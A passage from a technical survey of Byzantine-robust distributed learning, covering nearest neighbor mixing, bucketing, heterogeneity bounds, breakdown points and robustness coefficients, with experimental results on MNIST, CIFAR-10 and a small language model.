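With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, the bounds get worse with NNM. The lemma can improve on κ only if 8f/(n − f) is less than 1, that is, if f/n is below 1/9. For the trimmed mean, the proven bound with NNM is worse at any f. Every experiment in the paper used 17 workers, at least two of them Byzantine, and 2/17 is above 1/9, so the lemma cannot explain why NNM did well in them.

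### Experiments with 17 workers

The most demanding test used MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues divided the images among the workers at random, using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, a value so low that most of a worker's images come from only a few classes. The five attacks were mimic, label flipping, the two from 2019, and sign flipping, in which Byzantine workers send the negative of the honest average. For the 2019 attacks, they tried a range of strengths in every round and chose the one that moved the server's output furthest from the honest average.

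The table gives each method's accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most, averaged over five runs. Without an attack, ordinary training reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures are the highest test accuracy each model reached during 800 rounds, so they would not show a later collapse. This applies to all the methods and should not favour NNM in particular, but a real operator might end up with a worse model.

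For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, NNM gave the highest accuracy under all five attacks. With the geometric median, it did so only under Fall of Empires. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with NNM. Bucketing did better than NNM under sign flipping (91% to 86%) and slightly better under label flipping and mimic. The reason to use NNM with the geometric median is that it has no very bad result, which matters if the operator cannot know which attack to expect.

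The trimmed mean's results are the hardest to explain with the theory. Its κ already has the best possible order, yet its worst result rose from 27% to 79% with NNM. Without NNM, it also did much worse than the geometric median, whose κ does not have that order. Since κ describes the worst possible set of vectors, it may be a poor guide to the vectors that occur in training. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain the improvement.

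### Comparison with bucketing

Bucketing also averages vectors before aggregation, but it chooses them at random. The server shuffles the n vectors, divides them into buckets of size s, and passes the average of each bucket to the aggregation rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s. Random buckets also give every honest worker the same chance of influencing the result. The method requires almost no computation. Before NNM existed, it had already given Krum and the geometric median an expected error of the best possible order.

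One Byzantine vector can corrupt a whole bucket, however, so the Byzantine fraction may grow by a factor of s. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17 and buckets of two, up to 4 of the 9 buckets contain a Byzantine vector. Bucketing also reduces variance only on average over shuffles. If half the honest workers send −1 and half send 1, an unlucky shuffle may pair equal values and leave the bucket averages as far apart as the original values. This randomness remains even when workers compute exact gradients, so bucketing has no deterministic guarantee like the one for NNM. With small batches, both methods have guarantees only in expectation, and their error floors are of the same order.

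Bucketing with s = 2 improved accuracy in its authors' tests. When workers held different digits and there was no attack, it raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80% to 96%. Under the mimic attack, it raised the geometric median's accuracy from 79% to 91%, though Krum reached only 53%.

*Fixing by Mixing* compared bucketing fairly in some respects but put it at a disadvantage in others. On MNIST, the experiments used the recommended bucket size of two. With 6 or 8 Byzantine workers, the largest safe bucket holds one vector, so bucketing does nothing, which is a real limitation of the method. On CIFAR-10 with 2 Byzantine workers, the experiments used buckets of four, so up to 2 of the 5 buckets could be bad, whereas with buckets of two it would have been at most 2 of 9. With buckets of four, bucketing with either median stayed close to 10% accuracy under the attack from *A Little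 Is Enough* when the data differed moderately. The experiments also left out centered clipping, the rule that Karimireddy's group recommended most strongly for use with different data.

### Combining NNM with normalized momentum

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, added NNM to a method that fixes the length of each training step. Workers send their momentums, and the server mixes and aggregates them as before. It then divides the result by its length, so Byzantine workers can change the direction of a step but not its length. Fixing the length also helps with losses whose gradients change faster where the loss is steeper, which the standard smoothness assumption rules out.

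They proved that the gradient's length falls at a rate of K^(−1/4) over K rounds, down to a floor proportional to G. Their proof uses a version of κ based on distances instead of squared distances, and NNM then needs an extra assumption. Each honest vector's distance from the honest average must be at most C times the mean of those distances. This assumption is most restrictive when a single honest worker has unusual data. If 16 of 17 honest workers agree and one differs, C has to be at least 8.5, and with 3 Byzantine workers the bound for NNM is then weaker than the bound for the rule alone.

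Besides testing on MNIST, Bolatov and colleagues trained a small GPT-style language model on Shakespeare. The model had about 0.4 million parameters, and 3 of the 20 workers were Byzantine. Each worker had a different stretch of the text. With normalized steps, perplexity, which is roughly the number of characters that remain plausible at each step, fell from over 60 to between 10.1 and 10.7. This was the best result in most configurations, and the other methods reached about 11 to 13. Every method used NNM, so the experiment shows that training with NNM can work on a small language model and that normalization helps, but it does not measure how much NNM contributes.

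## How much error different data make unavoidable

The guarantees in *Fixing by Mixing* assume that a single number, G, limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ, whatever the current model is. Later in 2023, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues showed in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning problems.

Their example has two honest workers and a one-parameter model that predicts y as θx. One worker holds a single data point with x = 1 and y = 0, and the other holds one with x = 0 and y = 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the workers' gradients are θ and 0. Their average is θ/2 and their variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough, so an error bound of order (f/n)G² gives no guarantee for this problem.

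Training can still work well on such problems. In one test, 3 of 10 workers were Byzantine and each honest worker held one data point. Robust gradient descent using NNM and the trimmed mean successfully fitted a least-squares model, which the earlier theory could not explain.

### Letting the disagreement grow with the gradient

The paper replaced the old assumption with a weaker one, which researchers already used for federated learning without attackers. For every model θ:

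(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇Q_H(θ)‖²

The sum runs over the honest workers. Where their average gradient is zero, G alone now limits how much their gradients disagree. Elsewhere, the limit also grows with the size of the average gradient, at a rate set by B. The two-worker example satisfies this condition with G = 0 and B = 1, because the variance of the gradients and the squared average gradient are both θ²/4.

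For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues proved that the condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1. Here L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss, and μ measures how strongly the honest workers' average loss curves upwards. The formula can give a larger B² than necessary, such as 3 for the two workers, when 1 is enough.

### A breakdown point below one half

Under the new condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

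f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below this breakdown point, the squared length of the gradient at the final model can still be as large as

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

When B = 0, these reduce to the familiar limit of one half and the earlier lower bound. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) is 1/3 at B² = 0 and 1 at B² = 2. At B² = 3 the denominator is zero and no guarantee is possible, even though 80% of the workers are honest.

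As before, the proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same messages but different workers are honest. The new element is that the workers' losses differ in curvature as well as in the position of their minimum. In the case of 20 workers, they form three groups:

- 4 workers have a loss that curves upwards around a distant model z.
- 4 workers have an equally curved loss around 0.
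- 12 workers have a flatter loss, also with its minimum at 0.

The 12 workers are honest in both situations. If the 4 workers with their minimum at z are honest too, the best model lies between 0 and z, and the flatter the 12 losses are, the closer it is to z. If the other 4 are honest instead, the best model is 0. Any model the server chooses is therefore far from the best one in at least one situation.

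B limits how flat the 12 losses can be. If they were completely flat, 4 of the 16 honest workers would send some gradient v and 12 would send 0. The average would be v/4 and the variance 3/16 of the squared length of v, three times the squared length of the average. If B² is at least 3, the condition allows this however far away z is, so the error has no limit. For other numbers of workers, the ratio is (n − 2f)/f, which equals B² exactly when f/n = 1/(2 + B²). At B² = 2, the condition rules out completely flat losses, so the proof gives the 12 losses a ninth of the others' curvature, and G limits the distance to z.

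Allouah and colleagues also tested whether the breakdown point is lower in practice. They trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 10 honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and between 1 and 9 Byzantine workers that used sign flipping. The server applied NNM followed by Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. Every method failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

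A quarter is the theoretical breakdown point for B² = 2, but the experiment did not measure B separately, so it does not test the formula. The four methods might also have failed because of their own weaknesses rather than a limit that applies to every algorithm. The earlier theory allowed almost half of the workers to be Byzantine, and the experiment shows that this was unrealistic for these methods when data differ this much.

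### Reaching the limit

The paper also gives an upper bound for robust gradient descent, in which workers send exact gradients and the server uses a rule with robustness coefficient κ. If κB² < 1, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L · (Q_H(θ₀) − Q*) / ((1 − κB²)T)

In each round, the rule's squared error is at most κG² plus κB² times the squared length of the true gradient. The first term causes the error floor, and the second slows training. If κB² reached 1, the error could cancel the gradient completely. It is an open question whether this slowdown is unavoidable for every robust algorithm.

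A rule with the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would reach the exact breakdown point and come within a factor of four of the lower bound on the error. Allouah and colleagues knew of no such rule. With NNM, several rules come within a constant factor of this κ. When few workers are Byzantine, the constant multiplies the error floor but leaves its order optimal. It affects the breakdown point more seriously. If κ is c · f/(n − 2f), the guarantee requires f/n < 1/(2 + cB²), so a large c excludes many cases in which a better rule could succeed.

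In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) came closer with a rule based on the Huber estimator, a classical method in robust statistics. It works much like repeated centered clipping, but in each repetition the server sets the threshold using the distance from its current estimate to the 2f-th furthest vector, so it does not need to know the noise level. After enough repetitions, κ is close to 2f/(n − 3f) if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

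The table shows how many Byzantine workers out of 100 the guarantee κB² < 1 covers when B² = 2, calculated from the proven coefficients.

| Method | Largest f covered |
|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | 24 |
| Huber rule | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 |
| Trimmed mean with NNM | 4 |

The last three numbers depend on upper bounds for κ, so the rules may tolerate more Byzantine workers than this. That is particularly likely for NNM, which did much better in experiments than its bound suggests.

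Accelerated methods train faster but make the condition stricter. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, and accelerated methods need only about the square root of that. Gaucher and colleagues proved that an accelerated method can reach an error floor of the same optimal order, but only if κB² is below a constant times √(μ/L). When L/μ = 100, this limit on κB² is ten times lower than for ordinary gradient descent, ignoring constant factors. In their MNIST experiments, the accelerated methods also tolerated fewer Byzantine workers.

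### The smallest valid κ

If a rule satisfies the condition for one value of κ, it also satisfies it for every larger value. A published κ may therefore be larger than the rule requires because the proof was loose. Bareilles and colleagues defined κ* as the smallest valid value, which is the largest possible ratio of the rule's squared error to the variance of the honest vectors, over all sets of vectors and all possible honest groups. They call this notion of robustness optimal because no smaller constant would work, though the rule itself may not be optimal.

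They bounded κ* from both sides for Krum and for MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, their formulas give:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.13 | – |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum with m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The earlier upper bound for Krum was 6.75, so the improvement is small. For MultiKrum, the upper bound equals Krum's when m is small and starts to fall at around m = 39 in this case. This fits practitioners' preference for MultiKrum, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum's κ* is lower than Krum's.

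The lower bound for MultiKrum comes from an example in which 10 workers send −1, 80 send 0 and 10 send a value just below 1. MultiKrum discards the ten values at −1, whose scores are worst by a tiny margin, and outputs about 0.11. If the workers that sent −1 and 0 are the honest ones, the correct output is about −0.11. The ratio of squared error to honest variance is then one half, which is four times the lower bound that applies to every rule.

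The lower bounds also show where better proofs cannot help. With two or more Byzantine workers, Krum's κ* is at least 1, so Krum on its own cannot satisfy κB² < 1 if B is 1 or more. For MultiKrum with m = n − f, the lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f), so the condition cannot hold beyond f/n = 1/(2 + 4B²). At B² = 2 this limit is 10%, compared with 25% for the best possible rule. Comparable bounds for the trimmed mean and the medians are still missing.

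### Two error floors

With small batches, the honest vectors differ because of sampling noise as well as heterogeneity. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed both under the (G, B) condition. Without momentum, the error floor is of order

κσ²/(1 − κB²) + κG²/(1 − κB²)

Worker momentum removes the first term but not the second. The convergence rate is of order 1/√T with or without momentum. As in RESAM, β depends on the step size γ in the analysis, here as β = 1 − 32γL.

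Ruan and colleagues also proved that neither term can be smaller in general. For any κ and B with κB² < 1, they constructed a learning problem and an aggregation rule with coefficient κ for which the error stays at this order. The rule makes an error within the limit set by κ in every round, and these errors add up to a steady drift away from the best model.

These lower bounds apply to the constructed rule, not to every rule with the same κ. They show that an analysis that uses only κ cannot prove a better guarantee, but one that also uses other properties of a specific rule, such as the trimmed mean, might. The 2023 lower bound applies to every algorithm, but it is much weaker when κ is far above f/(n − 2f). For noise, the corresponding general result is a lower bound of order (f/n)σ², which Karimireddy and colleagues proved for methods without memory.

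Ruan and colleagues separated the two causes in experiments on MNIST. They trained a small neural network with 17 honest workers and compared four robust rules with plain averaging. There was no attacker, so differences between attacks cannot explain the results. When the workers had very different data and used batches of 64 images, the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging, and momentum made almost no difference. When the workers had similar data and used batches of a single image, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging unless training used momentum, which brought them close to it.

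They then combined very different data with single-image batches and made 4 of the 17 workers Byzantine. Momentum helped under all three attacks, but the results still fell short of plain averaging over the honest workers. A larger network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Part of the accuracy that robust rules lose without an attacker is unavoidable. According to Ruan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a robust rule is biased compared with plain averaging even if all n workers are honest. They measured the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of all n vectors, relative to the variance of those vectors. No robust rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − f).

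Suppose, as in the earlier example of zeros and ones, that 13 of 17 workers send 0 and 4 send 1. A server that must tolerate up to 4 Byzantine workers has to output 0. If all 17 are honest, the right answer is 4/17, or about 0.24, and the squared error is 4/13 of the variance of the workers' values.

The unavoidable error depends on the number of Byzantine workers the operator prepares for, rather than the number actually present. Preparing for 1 instead of 4 would lower the minimum ratio from 4/13 to 1/16. The bias also matters less when workers have similar data, because their vectors then have little variance.

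### How heterogeneity changes during training

The bounds so far take G and B as given. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the disagreement between workers from a model of their data. Its coauthors Nirupam Gupta and Rafael Pinot also worked on the 2023 papers. In the linear case, each honest worker i has its own true parameters θᵢ*. In every round it draws τ new examples, whose labels are a linear function of the inputs with these parameters, plus noise. The covariance of the inputs is the identity matrix on every worker.

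With unlimited data, worker i's gradient would be 2(θ − θᵢ*). The gradients of workers i and j would always differ by 2(θⱼ* − θᵢ*), wherever the model was, so B would be zero. With only τ examples, the covariance of each worker's sample differs slightly from the identity, and this matters more when the model is far from the true parameters. Averaged over training, the disagreement is at most of order

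Γ + ω² · (average squared length of the gradient) + (a label noise term)

where Γ is the average squared distance between two honest workers' true parameters. ω² plays the role of B², and both it and the noise term shrink roughly in proportion to 1/τ. The disagreement can thus be large early in training, when the gradient is long, but as the model improves it falls towards a level set by Γ and the label noise.

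More data can therefore replace the condition κB² < 1. Toso and colleagues proved convergence for any fixed κ once τ exceeds a threshold, which is higher for less accurate rules. As usual, fewer than half of the workers may be Byzantine, and an error of order κΓ remains however large the batches are. They proved a similar result for nonlinear regression, assuming that all honest workers' inputs have the same distribution and that the average loss has no stationary points other than its minima.

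This is consistent with the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²). The 2023 proof relies on honest losses with different curvatures, and in linear regression the covariance of the inputs determines the curvature. Toso and colleagues give every worker the same covariance, which excludes the cases that make B large, such as the example with two workers, where one has only the input 1 and the other only the input 0.

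Gaucher and colleagues made the connection with curvature explicit. For convex losses, if the second-derivative matrices of any two honest workers differ by at most Δ, the (G, B) condition holds with B² = 2Δ²/μ². If all workers draw m examples from the same distribution, Δ² shrinks roughly as 1/m, which agrees with the result for regression. But if one hospital's measurements vary much more than another's, the curvatures differ even with unlimited data, and larger batches cannot bring B to zero.

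The regression result also needs new examples in every round. A hospital with a fixed set of records has to reuse them, so its current model already depends on the data it uses to compute the next gradient. Toso and colleagues leave this case to future work.
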